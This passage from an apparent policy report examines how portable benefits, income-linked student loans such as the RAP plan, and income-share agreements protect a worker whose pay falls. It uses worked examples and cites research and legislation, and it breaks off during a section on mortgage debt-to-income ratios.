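The surveys give the platforms better support on flexibility. In Maryland, 74% of respondents preferred their current benefits and flexibility to higher benefits with less freedom over their work. But employment law doesn't require fixed shifts, so the trade-off assumed in the question would depend partly on companies' choices. On legislation, BW Research's report found that 59% of respondents wanted to remain contractors with companies required to contribute, 27% wanted to remain contractors without that requirement, and 14% wanted to be employees.

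That result is a problem for supporters of purely voluntary schemes. Bills in Massachusetts and New Jersey would make contributions compulsory, and Uber told Bloomberg Government that it preferred an industry-wide requirement, since many drivers work for several apps. A compulsory minimum would meet part of Evers's objection and still let workers choose their hours. It would leave open whether drivers should get a minimum wage and whether 4% is enough.

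### Health insurance tied to a job

Health insurance is the hardest benefit to make portable in the United States. Most working-age Americans get it through their own or a relative's employer, which usually pays most of the premium. In Britain, a layoff doesn't affect access to the National Health Service.

Federal law usually lets laid-off American workers keep a larger employer's health plan for up to 18 months, but they may have to pay the full premium plus a 2% fee. With a $750 monthly premium, the example borrower would owe $765 a month, or 64% of Florida's monthly unemployment benefit. The borrower could instead buy insurance on the public marketplace, but subsidies there depend on expected annual income, which is hard to predict with three irregular payers. Some employers give staff money to buy their own health insurance, but contractors don't qualify because they aren't on the payroll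 (Shortlister (2026)).

Portable accounts do little to fill this gap. Contributions based on earnings fall when work is scarce, but the premium stays the same. With all three payers contributing 4%, the borrower would get $160 towards a $750 premium in an average month and $100 in the bad month. Among DoorDash's Pennsylvania participants, 28% had no health insurance, but only about a tenth of the money drivers moved out of their accounts went on health costs. A company spokesperson told The Banner that health insurance was not a focus, because drivers value their independence and many have other jobs.

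The Fulcrum's *Gig Workers Need a Portable Safety Net* (2026) proposes "Individual Security Accounts" that would follow people between employers. To pay for health insurance, these accounts would need much larger contributions than any of the DoorDash pilots provided, or a public subsidy that did not shrink in a bad month. In the example, the mortgage, student loan and $750 premium total $3,106 a month. The borrower earns $2,500 in the bad month, so even with the $480 in the account, they could not cover those bills and would have nothing left for food.

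## Student loans whose payments follow income

The example borrower's $360 student loan payment depends on the size of the debt, but payments on an income-contingent loan depend on the borrower's income. If that income falls, the payment falls too, and the borrower takes longer to repay or never repays in full. About ten countries now run such a national scheme for university fees, according to IZA World of Labor's *Income-contingent loans in higher education financing*. The economist Milton Friedman proposed a private version in 1955, but a government can wait decades for its money and collect it through the tax system, which most private lenders cannot.

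### Five choices in the design

Two loans can both follow income and still treat the same layoff very differently, depending on five choices:

- How to calculate the payment. The loan can take a share of all income or only of income above some level. The payment may also stop rising once it reaches what a fixed schedule would charge.
- How much income to protect. Someone who earns less than the protected amount pays nothing.
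- What to do about unpaid interest. The example borrower's $40,000 debt builds up $233 of interest in its first month at 7%. If the payment is smaller than that, the debt grows unless the government waives the difference.
- When to forgive the rest. American plans cancel whatever remains after a set number of years.
- How quickly the payment responds. A loan that relies on last year's tax return charges a newly unemployed person as if they still had a job.

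The United States has made these choices differently six times since 1993. *Income-driven repayment for federal student loans* (Reber and Turner, 2026) traces the changes up to the Repayment Assistance Plan (RAP), which opened on July 1, 2026. The table applies four plans to the example borrower's debt. It assumes that the loans paid for an undergraduate degree and that the poverty line for a single person is about $16,000.

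| Plan | Payment on $84,000 | Payment on $48,000 | Payment on no income | Unpaid interest | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered Standard (fixed) | $360 | $360 | $360 | Does not arise | None; repaid in 15 years |
| Income-Based Repayment, newer version | $464 | $200 | $0 | Mostly added to the debt | 20 years |
| SAVE, now abolished | $200 | $50 | $0 | Waived | 20 years |
| RAP | $560 | $160 | $10 | Waived, with up to $50 a month off the principal | 30 years |

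Borrowers on Income-Based Repayment (IBR) pay 10% of their income above 1.5 times the poverty line, but never more than they would on a ten-year fixed schedule. Under SAVE, which the Biden administration introduced in 2023, borrowers paid 5% of their income above 2.25 times the poverty line.

People who have taken out or consolidated federal loans since July 1, 2026 can choose only between RAP and the Tiered Standard Plan, according to the National Consumer Law Center's guide *Major July Changes to Federal Student Loan Repayment*. The Tiered Standard Plan has fixed payments over 10 years for debts below $25,000, 15 years for debts like the example borrower's, and up to 25 years for debts of $100,000 or more. People with only older loans can still use IBR.

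### RAP before and after the pay cut

RAP ignores the poverty line and takes a percentage of all income:

payment = (rate × annual income ÷ 12) − $50 for each dependant, with a minimum of $10

Under RAP, borrowers pay 1% of their income if they earn between $10,000 and $20,000. The rate rises by one percentage point for every further $10,000, up to 10% above $100,000. On $84,000 the rate is 8%, or $560 a month. That is $200 more than the fixed payment on the Tiered Standard Plan, so the borrower would do better on that plan while the higher-paying job lasted. On $48,000 the RAP rate is 4%, or $160 a month, and the borrower can switch to RAP at any time.

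After the switch, the mortgage and student loan take 54% of gross pay instead of 59%. The $200 saving covers about a fifth of the $1,010 a month the borrower would need to return to the share they paid before their income fell. RAP can't do much more, because most of the problem is the mortgage. But unlike six months of forbearance, the lower payment lasts as long as the lower pay does and leaves no arrears.

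The $160 monthly payment doesn't cover the $233 of monthly interest. If the borrower pays on time, the government waives the unpaid $73 and takes $50 off the principal. If the borrower's salary stayed at $48,000 for 30 years, they would pay $57,600 in total, and the government would then cancel the remaining $22,000. If their salary instead rose by 3% a year, they would clear the debt in about 19 years.

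RAP applies each rate to the whole of a borrower's income, so the payment jumps at every $10,000 step from $20,000 to $100,000. A borrower who earns exactly $50,000 owes 4%, or $2,000 a year. One more dollar of pay raises the rate to 5% and the bill to $2,500. Ignoring tax, a pay rise of less than about $526 would leave that borrower worse off. The jump grows from $200 a year at an income of $20,000 to $1,000 at $100,000.

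The higher payment doesn't shrink the example borrower's debt any faster, because the principal falls by $50 a month whether the payment is $167 or $208. Until the payment passes about $283, which requires an income above $60,000, the extra money replaces interest that the government would otherwise have waived. The $500 is therefore a real loss, on top of any extra tax and lost benefits from the same pay rise.

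Inflation moves borrowers into higher payment rates even when their pay buys no more, because Congress fixed the income steps in dollars. If prices and the borrower's pay both rise by 3% a year, after nine years the salary is about $62,600. It buys no more than $48,000 did at the start, but the rate is now 6% and the monthly payment is $313. Older plans avoid this problem because their formulas use the poverty line, which rises with prices.

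Marriage can cancel the relief. If the borrower's spouse also earns $48,000 and the couple file a joint tax return, RAP sets the payment at 9% of their combined $96,000, or $720 a month. Filing separately brings the payment back to $160 but often raises their tax. Parents cannot use RAP for loans they take out for a child's education, so a 55-year-old who loses an office job while repaying a new parent loan has only the fixed plan.

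### Who gains and loses under RAP

JPMorganChase's *The new income-driven repayment plan* (2025) applied RAP's rules to bank and loan records for 1.1 million households. It compared RAP with the plans in force before 2023, which is fairer than comparing it with SAVE, because the courts blocked SAVE before many people had made payments under it.

About a quarter of households with student debt would get a lower payment from an income-linked plan under either set of rules. Among them, people earning roughly $30,000 to $60,000 would generally pay less under RAP, by up to 1% of income, as the example borrower does ($160 instead of $200). People with lower or higher incomes would pay more, by about 2% of income. The median low-income borrower would pay $5,300 over ten years instead of $450, largely because many low-income borrowers paid nothing under the old rules.

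In return, the typical low-income borrower would owe 28% less after ten years than at the start, whereas under the older plans the balance would have grown by 46%. This is an improvement, because a growing balance can demoralise someone who has never missed a payment, but it matters less to someone who cannot afford $44 a month.

The typical household would finish repaying in 18.4 years, but a quarter would take 27 years or more, and about 19% would reach the 30-year limit. Federal revenue would be about 5% higher than under the older plans.

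These projections are for people whose careers go fairly well. The ten-year figures assume that everyone's pay grows by 4% a year. That would not hold if many workers lost their jobs to automation, and more people would end up near the 30-year limit. The revenue estimate assumes that everyone who would benefit from a plan joins it, which has never happened.

### The first months after a layoff

A borrower with no income owes $10 a month under RAP if the loan company knows about the layoff. If the company relies on last year's tax return, it will charge $560 based on an income of $84,000, unless the borrower sends proof that the pay has stopped. Over a year on the new salary, paying $560 a month instead of $160 would cost an extra $4,800. Staying on the $360 fixed plan would make more sense than joining RAP with an out-of-date income.

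Borrowers who lose a job can also pause payments through an unemployment deferment, and those with very low incomes can do so through an economic hardship deferment. According to NCLC, the new law abolishes both deferments and limits general forbearance for loans issued on or after July 1, 2027. Older loans keep these protections, so the change will most affect students who borrow from the 2027–28 academic year onward and then face a bad job market.

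RAP is a better deal than a deferment for someone who manages to enrol. During a deferment, interest on most loans keeps building up, so a year without payments could add $2,800 to the example borrower's debt. A year of $10 payments under RAP would reduce the debt by $120, and the government would waive the rest of the interest. But a deferment requires nothing from a household that has just lost its income, while RAP requires an application, up-to-date proof of income and an on-time payment every month. NCLC expects that losing both the deferments and the $0 payment may push more people into default.

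Payments based on annual income also don't adjust when pay varies from month to month. If the $48,000 job is hourly and pay drops by 21% one month, the RAP payment is still $160.

Britain handles this much better. Employers there deduct student loan repayments from each pay packet, along with income tax. People who started university in England since August 2023 repay 9% of pay above £25,000 a year, or £2,083 a month. Someone who earned £2,600 in March would repay £46. If shorter hours cut April's pay by 21%, to £2,054, they would repay nothing and wouldn't have to tell anybody. People who earn more than £2,083 in some months but stay below £25,000 over the year can claim their repayments back.

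However, payroll collection requires an employer. Even in Britain, self-employed graduates repay once a year through their tax returns, so a freelancer with irregular income gets no monthly adjustment. The British system is also expensive. *Payback Time*, a 2017 brief from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, reported that costs had run far above forecasts and that half of students were not expected to earn enough to repay in full. England has since lengthened the wait for forgiveness to 40 years for new students.

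Australia, which started the first national scheme in 1989, also collects through employers and tax returns. Until 2025 its repayments rose in steps, as RAP's do now, because a graduate whose income passed a threshold owed a percentage of all of it. Since the 2025–26 tax year, graduates have owed nothing on the first A$67,000 and 15 cents of each dollar between that and A$125,000. The United States adopted a stepped formula a year after Australia had largely dropped its own.

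Congress could remove the jumps in RAP payments by applying each rate only to the income within its band. That would also cut the monthly payment on an income of $48,000 from $160 to about $77, so Congress would have to raise the rates to collect the same amount.

### Missed payments and the end of SAVE

At the end of September 2026, 10.9% of the $1.656 trillion in student debt on Americans' credit reports was at least 90 days late or in default, up from 9.4% a year earlier, according to Farrington (2026), in *New York Fed*. The annual rate at which balances became 90 days late fell to 7.72% from 14.26% a year before, but the overdue share still rose because loans that fall this far behind tend to stay behind.

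*Student loan delinquency is hitting older borrowers hardest* (Blake, 2026) reports from official data that more than 9.3 million people, over a fifth of all federal student loan borrowers, were in default in June. The number had risen by about 400,000 since March. People who had recently defaulted were 38.9 years old on average, and one in five of those with a mortgage was behind on their mortgage payments too.

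Automation probably explains little of the recent rise in student loan delinquency. The government suspended payments from March 2020 until the autumn of 2023, and kept missed payments off credit reports for another year. When reporting resumed, repayment problems that had built up over years appeared all at once. In the New York Fed's figures, the rate of new serious delinquency rose from 0.70% at the end of 2024 to 16.19% a year later, far too fast for any change in the job market to be the main cause.

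Default can cost more than the payments would have. After about a year without payment, the government can take tax refunds and up to 15% of a borrower's pay without going to court. For someone earning $48,000, the deduction from pay could be around $500 a month, three times the RAP payment and well above the fixed payment.

Most people in the example borrower's position could avoid default by joining an income-linked plan. Herbst (2023), in *The Impact of Income-Driven Repayment on Student Borrower Outcomes*, used the fact that a loan company's automatic dialling system reached some borrowers and not others partly by chance. He found that enrolling in an income-linked plan cut delinquency by 22 percentage points within eight months. This is much stronger evidence than the low default rates in such plans, which could simply mean that organised people are more likely to enrol. Reber and Turner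 cite research on people with small debts, who default the most, which suggests that failing to enrol is often a bigger obstacle than the size of the payment.

When a court order ended the SAVE plan in March 2026, about 7.5 million borrowers needed a new plan at once. The courts had frozen SAVE in 2024, so many had made no payments for two years, and some hadn't paid since before the pandemic. On July 1, loan companies began sending notices that gave people 90 days to choose another plan, and the first group then got 30 days more. Those who do nothing go onto a fixed plan (Blake (2026), in *Major student loan deadline passes*). A borrower earning $48,000 with $40,000 of older debt would pay $464 a month on the ten-year schedule, up from $50 under SAVE.

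By late October, nearly 2 million people had chosen a plan and up to 5.5 million were still waiting (Blake 2026, *Student loan shake-up could impact millions of borrowers*). Some had passed both deadlines without hearing what they would owe. In November, a court ruling let the forced moves continue, and some IBR applicants had to sort out enrolment errors (Minsky 2026, *3 Major SAVE Plan Updates as Student Loan Borrowers Face New Challenges*). The federal office in charge has lost 40% of its staff.

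Income-linked loans may give weak protection against sudden job loss if borrowers have to apply for the lower payments. A wave of layoffs would send many people to the same office at once to prove that their incomes had changed, while their fixed payments still came due. Making the income-linked plan the default would help them more than offering a more generous formula that they have to apply for.

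### Do borrowers earn less to pay less?

Income-contingent loans carry the same moral hazard as other insurance, and the best measurement of it comes from Australia. *Insurance Versus Moral Hazard in Income-Contingent Student Loan Repayment* (De Silva 2024) uses tax records for all 4 million people who held a government student loan between 1991 and 2019. Nearly everyone in Australia who borrows for university has this kind of loan, so the results don't depend on who picked which plan.

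The government raised the income at which borrowers started repaying from about A$26,000 in 2004 to about A$35,000 in 2005. Borrowers just above the new threshold had to repay 4% of their entire income, so a graduate on A$35,000 who earned one more dollar owed A$1,400.

An unusual number of borrowers had incomes just below the repayment threshold. If they had ignored the rule, their incomes would have been spread smoothly on both sides of the threshold. When the threshold moved, the cluster at A$26,000 disappeared and a new one formed just under A$35,000. People without student debt showed no such change, which rules out most other explanations, such as a change in tax rates.

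Some of these borrowers could have been hiding income rather than working less. But in the 2016 census, people just below the line reported working about an hour a week less than people just above it, or one to two weeks a year. The cluster was also almost as large among wage earners, whose employers report their pay to the tax office.

Some groups responded much more than others:

- Hospitality workers, who can often turn down a shift, were 80% more numerous just below the line than just above it. Among IT professionals the difference was only 5%.
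- People with larger debts responded more. They were less likely ever to repay in full, so avoiding a payment this year was more likely to save them money for good.
- People short of cash responded more. The cluster was about twice as large among the quarter with the smallest retirement savings as among the quarter with the largest, and people just below the line spent more of their income on housing.

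De Silva built a model of how people choose their working hours over a lifetime and fitted it to these patterns. About 60% of the clustering came from people who might never finish repaying. The other 40% came from a need for liquidity, as some people would rather have A$1,400 now even if they had to pay it back later. The overall response was modest, partly because only about one person in five could change their hours in any given year. Chapman and Leigh had earlier found the same clustering in *Do very high tax rates induce bunching?* and judged it economically small.

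RAP's steps are smaller than Australia's main one. Crossing $50,000 adds 1% of income to a borrower's payments, compared with 4% at the Australian step, and de Silva found little clustering at Australia's minor steps of half a percentage point. RAP's steps serve no useful purpose and will probably make some bar staff and delivery drivers turn down work in December, but they are unlikely to change much for salaried staff.

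### How much insurance is best

De Silva also used the model to find the income-contingent loan that would leave existing borrowers best off while raising as much as a fixed 25-year schedule. In the 2024 draft, that loan protected income up to about A$27,000 in 2005 money, roughly US$32,000 in 2023, and took 33% of everything above that until the debt was repaid. If people never changed their hours, the best loan would have protected 40% more income and taken 63% of income above that level. Moral hazard therefore reduces the best amount of insurance, but not nearly enough to make fixed payments the better choice.

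In the draft, switching to the best loan was worth as much to borrowers as a permanent 1.3% rise in their spending. The published version, de Silva (2025), lowers this to 0.8%, so the draft's other figures may also be somewhat inaccurate. A 0.8% gain without extra public spending is still a good result.

Two more findings bear on American policy. Fixed payments with a right to pause did worse than the income-contingent loan, because that loan collects faster from people who are doing well and can use the money to protect people who aren't. RAP also collects faster from high earners, since it doesn't cap payments at the fixed amount, but they can avoid this by staying on the fixed plan. Forgiveness after 20 years also made borrowers worse off at the same cost, because the government had to pay for it by collecting at lower incomes, which took money from young people who were short of cash.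 De Silva says in Stanford's *What if student loan payments were tied to your paycheck?* that forgiveness also encourages people to lower their incomes as the forgiveness date approaches.

The loan that de Silva finds best might not suit the example borrower, though. On the old salary, 33% of income above $32,000 is $1,430 a month, which would clear $40,000 in about two and a half years with no interest, as the model assumes. That is fine if the layoff comes after those years. On the new salary the payment would be $440, which is more than the fixed $360, and together with the mortgage it would take 61% of gross pay. The model includes incomes, savings and a student loan, but no mortgage payment that people can't easily change. A more useful loan for this household would take a smaller share of income for longer.

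The model also treats each borrower's income loss as unrelated to other borrowers' losses. If many borrowers lost income at once, fewer high earners would be paying faster to make up for the lower payments.

### Insurance or a hidden grant

Critics of generous repayment plans also worry that colleges could raise their prices. If students expect the government to cancel much of what they borrow, the loan is in effect a grant, and they have less reason to care what a course costs.

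Under RAP, two people who each earn $48,000 both pay $160 a month, even if one owes $40,000 and the other owes $80,000. The first gets $73 of interest waived each month and the second gets $307. If neither expects to finish repaying, the extra $40,000 is free to the person who borrowed it. Reber and Turner add that the largest subsidies go to people with large debts, who often have graduate degrees and high lifetime earnings. This makes forgiveness a poor way to help people from low-income families, who would gain more from a grant they knew about before applying.

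The government has repeatedly misjudged the cost of these loans. Since 2013, changes in its assumptions about which plans people would choose and what they would earn have added almost $140 billion to cost estimates. Estimates of what SAVE would have cost over ten years ranged from $276 billion to $455 billion.

Only a small part of SAVE's cost came from people working less. In de Silva's draft, replacing a fixed schedule with SAVE cost the government about A$3,300 per borrower, and only about A$500 of that came from people changing their hours. The rest came from the lower payments themselves, because SAVE required very little from people who would have earned the same anyway.

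The claim about tuition is harder to settle. Reber and Turner leave open whether students or colleges end up with the subsidy. Colleges are most likely to raise prices when students can borrow the full amount charged, as American graduate students could until this July. New graduate students can borrow at most $20,500 a year, or $50,000 in professional courses such as law and medicine. JPMorganChase expects these limits to affect tuition far more than RAP will. In Australia the government controls most undergraduate fees, so universities there have little room to raise them, even when loans are generous.

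That suggests dealing with tuition through loan limits or price controls and leaving the protection against low income unchanged. The case for this protection is strongest for people like the example borrower, who took out an ordinary loan, repaid it for years and then lost a well-paid job. Nobody could have chosen a course or college at 18 expecting that layoff, so lower payments afterwards are true insurance.

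The case for tying payments to income is weaker for a student who enrols now in a subject whose graduates already struggle to find work. If AI keeps reducing entry-level hiring in some fields, both the student and the college may expect it, yet loans repaid under a plan like RAP would still fund the course. Early versions of RAP would have made colleges repay some of the waived interest and principal. JPMorganChase estimates that recovering the full waived amount from them would have put federal revenue 28% above its level under the older plans, instead of 5%. Colleges would then have a reason to shrink courses that no longer lead to jobs, but they would also pay for graduates who lost good careers 15 years after graduating.

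## Income-share agreements and other loans repaid from earnings

Private investors have also tried to finance students through income-share agreements, in which a student receives money now and pays a fixed share of earnings for a set period. These agreements could pay for retraining that federal loans don't cover, without adding a fixed bill for someone who has just lost a job.

### Why an investor might want a share

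Milton Friedman argued in a 1955 essay, republished by EdChoice as *The Role of Government in Education*, that ordinary bank loans are poorly suited to education. A bank that lends money for a building can sell the building if the borrower stops paying, but it cannot sell an education, which produces income only if the graduate chooses to work. To cover losses from students who never repaid, a bank would have to charge every student a high interest rate, which would deter those with other assets to lose.

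Investors in risky companies deal with this by buying shares, so that the successes pay for the failures. Friedman suggested buying a share of a student's earnings in the same way. He suspected that private firms had not done so mainly because it costs a lot to track people's incomes for decades as they move around. He therefore sketched a government version:

annual payment = x% × (earnings − y), for each $1,000 received

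Here y is roughly what people earn without the training, and the government sets x so that the scheme pays for itself. Reber and Turner point out that in 1969 the left-of-centre economist James Tobin had a similar idea, which he called a National Youth Endowment.

### What the example borrower would pay

Private agreements usually take 2% to 10% of income for two to ten years, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Federal Shake-Ups and the Rise of Income Share Agreements* (2026). Most charge nothing below a minimum income and stop once the student has paid a set multiple of the original sum, often 1.2 to 2.5.

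Suppose the example borrower had financed the $40,000 this way, at 8% of gross pay for 120 monthly payments. Payments pause in any month when pay is below $3,333 ($40,000 a year), and total payments can't exceed $80,000. The table also applies Friedman's formula, with y at $40,000 and x at 0.2%, which comes to 8% of pay above $40,000.

| Monthly payment | Old job | No job | New job |
|---|---|---|---|
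| Fixed student loan | $360 | $360 | $360 |
| Income-share agreement | $560 | $0 | $320 |
| Friedman's formula | $293 | $0 | $53 |

The agreement helps a great deal while the borrower has no job, but in the new job it saves only $40 a month compared with the fixed loan. The agreement and the mortgage together take 58% of gross pay, compared with 59% for the fixed loan and the mortgage. Friedman's formula gives much more relief because it ignores the first $40,000 of pay, although he set no end date for the payments.

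Payments under the agreement adjust quickly if the investor checks pay every month. When short hours cut pay at the new job by 21%, to $3,160, the borrower owes nothing that month.

A borrower who kept the old salary for ten years would pay $67,200, equivalent to an interest rate of about 11.4%. A borrower on the new salary for all ten years would pay $38,400, which is less than they received. If the borrower were laid off exactly halfway through and started the new job at once, they would pay $52,800, equivalent to about 6.8%. That is almost the same as the rate on the 7% loan, so this agreement is a bargain mainly for people whose pay is low from the start.

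### Yale's shared debt

In the early 1970s Yale wanted to raise its fees by about $1,500 over five years, and its president asked Tobin for a way to spare the students, according to Higher Education Strategy Associates' *The Yale Tuition Postponement Option*. In the plan's first semester, 1,350 students borrowed a total of $1 million (The Harvard Crimson's *Yale Plan Opens Option* (1971)). Each would pay a share of income, based on the amount borrowed, until their whole class had cleared its joint debt. Yale expected this to take about 26 years, and the Oregon Legislature gives the upper limit as 35.

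Yale's plan failed because it made each class repay its debt as a group. If 100 people each borrow $5,000 at 7% interest and each pays $423 a year, the class clears its $500,000 debt in 26 years. If 15 people stop paying, the other 85 contribute about $36,000 a year, barely more than the first year's interest of $35,000, and the debt lasts about 54 years. If everyone pays but the interest rate is 9%, the debt never shrinks. Actual contributions would rise with incomes, which helps, but Yale's classes faced both heavy default and the high interest rates of the period.

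About 3,300 people had joined by the time Yale closed the scheme in 1978, according to the Yale Daily News. Angry alumni threatened to sue, and in 1999 the university paid off part of the debt for those who had not defaulted. Yale's president, Richard Levin, conceded that the experiment had "several design flaws". Alumni had agreed to support classmates who earned little but ended up supporting classmates who didn't pay. Later agreements put that loss on the investor and give each student a separate contract with an end date.

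### Purdue's Back a Boiler

Purdue University in Indiana revived the idea in 2016, offering income-share agreements as an alternative to private loans and federal loans to parents. Students paid for about ten years and owed nothing until they earned at least $20,000 a year, according to the Purdue Research Foundation, which managed the fund. Purdue University's *Back a Boiler* page listed more than 1,200 contracts worth $13.9 million, an average of about $11,600, for students in more than 150 subjects. Investors provided the money, and the second fund had 11 investors (Inside INdiana Business' *Millions Raised For ‘Back a Boiler’*).

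The economist Kevin Mumford found that students who signed income-share agreements were more likely than other students to choose subjects that lead to lower pay, and that they took lower-paid jobs after graduating. Because payments were a share of salary, investors collected less from them than they would have from typical graduates. Mumford attributed these choices to moral hazard, since a student who must hand over part of any salary has less reason to seek a high one. Herbst and Hendren (2021), in *Opportunity Unraveled*, suspect adverse selection, in which students who already expect modest pay are the keenest to sign. Only a trial that offered the contracts at random could show which explanation is right.

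Purdue stopped signing up students in June 2022, after moving from one administrator, Vemo Education, to another that would manage existing contracts but not create new ones (Tamez-Robledo, 2022, *Purdue University Suspends Income-Share Agreements, Its Loan Alternative*). Vemo was going out of business, other colleges were withdrawing too, and lawsuits were mounting (The Hechinger Report, *Twilight of income share agreements to pay for college*). The large university's apparent difficulty in replacing one small firm suggests that Friedman was right to worry about administration, though it doesn't prove that Purdue's contracts lost money.

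### A retraining school's contracts

BloomTech, formerly Lambda School, charged $20,000 for six to nine months of training in web development or data science, which a displaced office worker might consider. Graduates who earned more than $50,000 in a related job paid 17% of their pre-tax income until they had made 24 payments or paid $30,000, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. The school signed at least 11,000 of these income-share agreements.

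If the example borrower retrained and got back to $84,000, the payments would be $1,190 a month for two years. Together with the mortgage and student loan, they would take 51% of gross pay. A graduate earning $48,000 would owe nothing, but someone whose pay rose from $50,000 to $50,001 would owe $8,500 a year, compared with a $500 increase for federal borrowers at the same income.

The main trouble was what BloomTech told students. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, found that the school had made false claims about its job-placement rates, and had wrongly told students that the agreements were not loans and that it was paid only when they got good jobs (CFPB's *BloomTech Inc. and Austen Allred* (2024)). The bureau permanently banned the school from consumer lending and cancelled the agreements of graduates who had not had a qualifying job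 in the past year. A share of earnings gives a school a reason to teach well only if the school keeps the contract, because a school that sells it to investors gets its money before the student finds work.

### American law in late 2026

No federal statute deals specifically with income-share agreements. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Better Future Forward, Inc* (2021) treated them as private education loans, which means providers must disclose the cost of credit and cannot penalise early repayment. Lawyers at Troutman doubted that the bureau's current leadership would take the same view, and its managers have been trying to cut its staff from almost 2,000 to several hundred.

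States have begun to regulate income-share agreements. In August 2025 Illinois became the first to pass a law written specifically for them (Pollack (2025), *Illinois Passes Landmark Bill Regulating Income Share Agreements*). It caps the share of income, the number of payments and the effective interest rate, and it ends the obligation if the student dies or becomes permanently disabled. Oregon has told some providers that they need a lending licence (Hudson Cook's *CFS Bites of the Month 2025 Annual Review*).

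In June 2026 Senators Todd Young, Mark Warner and Chris Coons introduced a bipartisan federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Outcomes-Based Financing (OBF) for Students Act* (2026). It would:

- limit payments to 20% of income, counting all of a student's agreements of this kind;
- require a minimum income of at least 2.5 times the poverty line for one person, or about $40,000;
- allow at most 240 monthly payments over 30 years;
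- let people discharge the obligation in bankruptcy like ordinary consumer debt, which is very hard to do with student loans.

The bill caps the effective interest rate at roughly 12%, but only for people who earn up to 3.5 times the poverty line, or about $56,000. Investors could still collect more from successful graduates, as Friedman's scheme requires. A matching House bill went to committee (LegiScan's *Outcomes-Based Financing (OBF) for Students Act* (2026)), and both have the same January deadline as the portable benefits bills.

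### What students know and investors don't

A clearer law would not remove the selection problem. Suppose an investor offers to buy 10% of one future year's pay from three students who expect to earn $30,000, $50,000 and $70,000. The investor can't tell them apart, so the most it can offer without losing money is $5,000, the average value of the three shares. To avoid risk, each student would accept as little as 90% of what their share is worth. The third student wants at least $6,300 and declines. The investor can then offer at most $4,000, the average value of the other two shares, but the second student wants at least $4,500 and also declines, leaving only the student who expects to earn the least.

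Herbst and Hendren tested whether real students know enough for this to happen. They used a survey that asked over 20,000 first-year students in 2012 what they expected to earn and whether they expected to graduate, and that followed up with them five years later. The students' answers predicted what happened even after accounting for facts an investor could see, such as the college and the student's background. When they enrolled, students could predict about half of the eventual variation in their incomes.

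For an investor to break even, a typical student would have to expect to repay $1.64, in today's money, for every $1 received. Students dislike risk enough to pay something extra for protection, but the researchers estimate that none would pay that much, so no price is acceptable to both sides. Loans that people repay only if they find a job come closest to working, at $1.19 per $1 received, because students know less in advance about unemployment than about pay, but that market fails too.

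These figures depend on students' survey answers and on an assumption about how averse students are to risk, although the conclusion held when the assumed aversion was considerably stronger. The published version, Herbst and Hendren (2024), keeps the $1.64 figure and finds moral hazard a less likely explanation for the missing market.

When automation causes a collapse in an occupation that neither students nor investors can foresee, it doesn't drive away the students who expect to earn well, because they know no more about it than investors do. But if everyone can see a decline coming, investors will offer terms that reflect it. The Senate bill would explicitly let providers set terms using the past earnings of each course's graduates, so students in a field where hiring had already fallen would get worse offers or none.

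### What this means for government

Australia comes close to making everyone join its scheme. A government that keeps its scheme voluntary can instead subsidise it until it attracts people with good prospects. High earners in the United States can avoid RAP, so it may need some subsidy, as Reber and Turner accept.

Herbst and Hendren estimate that each dollar the government spent subsidising voluntary income-share agreements would bring students $1.86 of benefit, after counting the tax lost because people work a little less. Grants to all students would bring $1.17. The income-share agreements do better because they send more help to people whose careers go badly. This supports income-linked public loans more than tax breaks for private providers, who would still have an incentive to pick the safest students.

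### Loans for a spell without work

Bruce Chapman, an economist who helped design Australia's student loans, thinks governments could use the same kind of loan for other purposes. *Reinventing Student Loans* (Chapman 2013) describes proposals to lend farmers money during droughts, extend parental leave and collect small criminal fines. Australia already lends this way for vocational training as well as university.

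The proposal closest to the example borrower's problem comes from the economists Joshua Gans and Stephen King. Their "housing lifeline" would lend poor households money for housing costs during a temporary setback such as unemployment, and collect it as a share of later income. If a wider version lent the borrower $14,136, enough to cover six months of both loans, and took back 3% of gross pay without interest, it would compare with forbearance like this:

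| Share of gross pay taken by all debt payments | Forbearance, repaid over two years | Income-linked loan |
|---|---|---|
| Pay recovers to $7,000 a month | 42% | 37% |
| Pay stays at $4,000 a month | 74% | 62% |

On the lower pay, the borrower would take almost ten years to repay the loan. The loan is a much gentler way to get through six months without work, but 62% is still more than the 59% that the borrower could barely afford before. A voluntary scheme would also attract the people least likely to repay, as Chapman warns.

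### Collecting through the tax system

Chapman reports that Australia spends less than 4% of student loan repayments on collecting them, because the tax office already knows nearly everyone's income. It loses about another 2% because some graduates move abroad. Countries without a reliable income tax can't copy this system, and neither can private firms, which have no tax office.

The Senate bill shows how awkward the private alternative is. If borrowers don't send proof of income, the provider could assume that they earn up to 10% more than last year. With the 8% agreement, the example borrower could lose the $84,000 job, fail to send proof and be charged $616 a month. The provider would have to correct the charge if proof arrived within a year. The bill would also let borrowers authorise the tax authority to share their returns, but in the month of a layoff the latest return would still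 show the old salary.

### If everyone's pay falls together

Suppose a fund holds 100 of the 8% agreements, and half the graduates earn $50,000 and half earn $84,000. The fund collects about $44,700 a month. If AI cut all their salaries by 25%, the lower-paid half would drop below the minimum income and pay nothing, and the fund would collect $21,000 a month, 53% less. A fund for one trade, such as web development, is the most exposed to this risk. Its investors would probably stop offering new agreements just as more people needed to retrain.

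Under Yale's arrangement, the graduates would bear the loss. In the class of 100, if contributions fell 25%, they would no longer cover the interest, and the joint debt would grow every year.

A government could borrow to cover the loss, but its tax revenue would be falling at the same time, and borrowing would break Friedman's rule that the scheme pays for itself. If graduates' pay fell from $84,000 to $63,000, the rate on income above $40,000 would have to rise from 8% to about 15% to raise the same money, and graduates would pay that higher rate just after losing a quarter of their salary.

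## Getting a mortgage with an irregular income

Before approving a mortgage, a lender has to judge whether the borrower can repay, a process called underwriting. People whose pay varies can fail at this stage even when they earn as much as salaried applicants. By contrast, a student can take out a federal loan without proving any income, because the government collects later from whatever the graduate earns.

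### The debt-to-income ratio

Lenders rely heavily on one ratio:

debt-to-income ratio = (housing payment + other monthly debt payments) ÷ gross monthly income

The housing payment normally includes property tax and home insurance, though the examples below leave them out. The example borrower's ratio was 34% on the old salary and 59% on the new one. The Lenders Network's *Conventional Loan Self-Employed* gives a limit of 45% for ordinary loans, or 50% for strong applicants. The limit is 56.99% for loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that helps people with small deposits. The borrower could therefore have bought the house before the layoff but could not refinance it afterwards.

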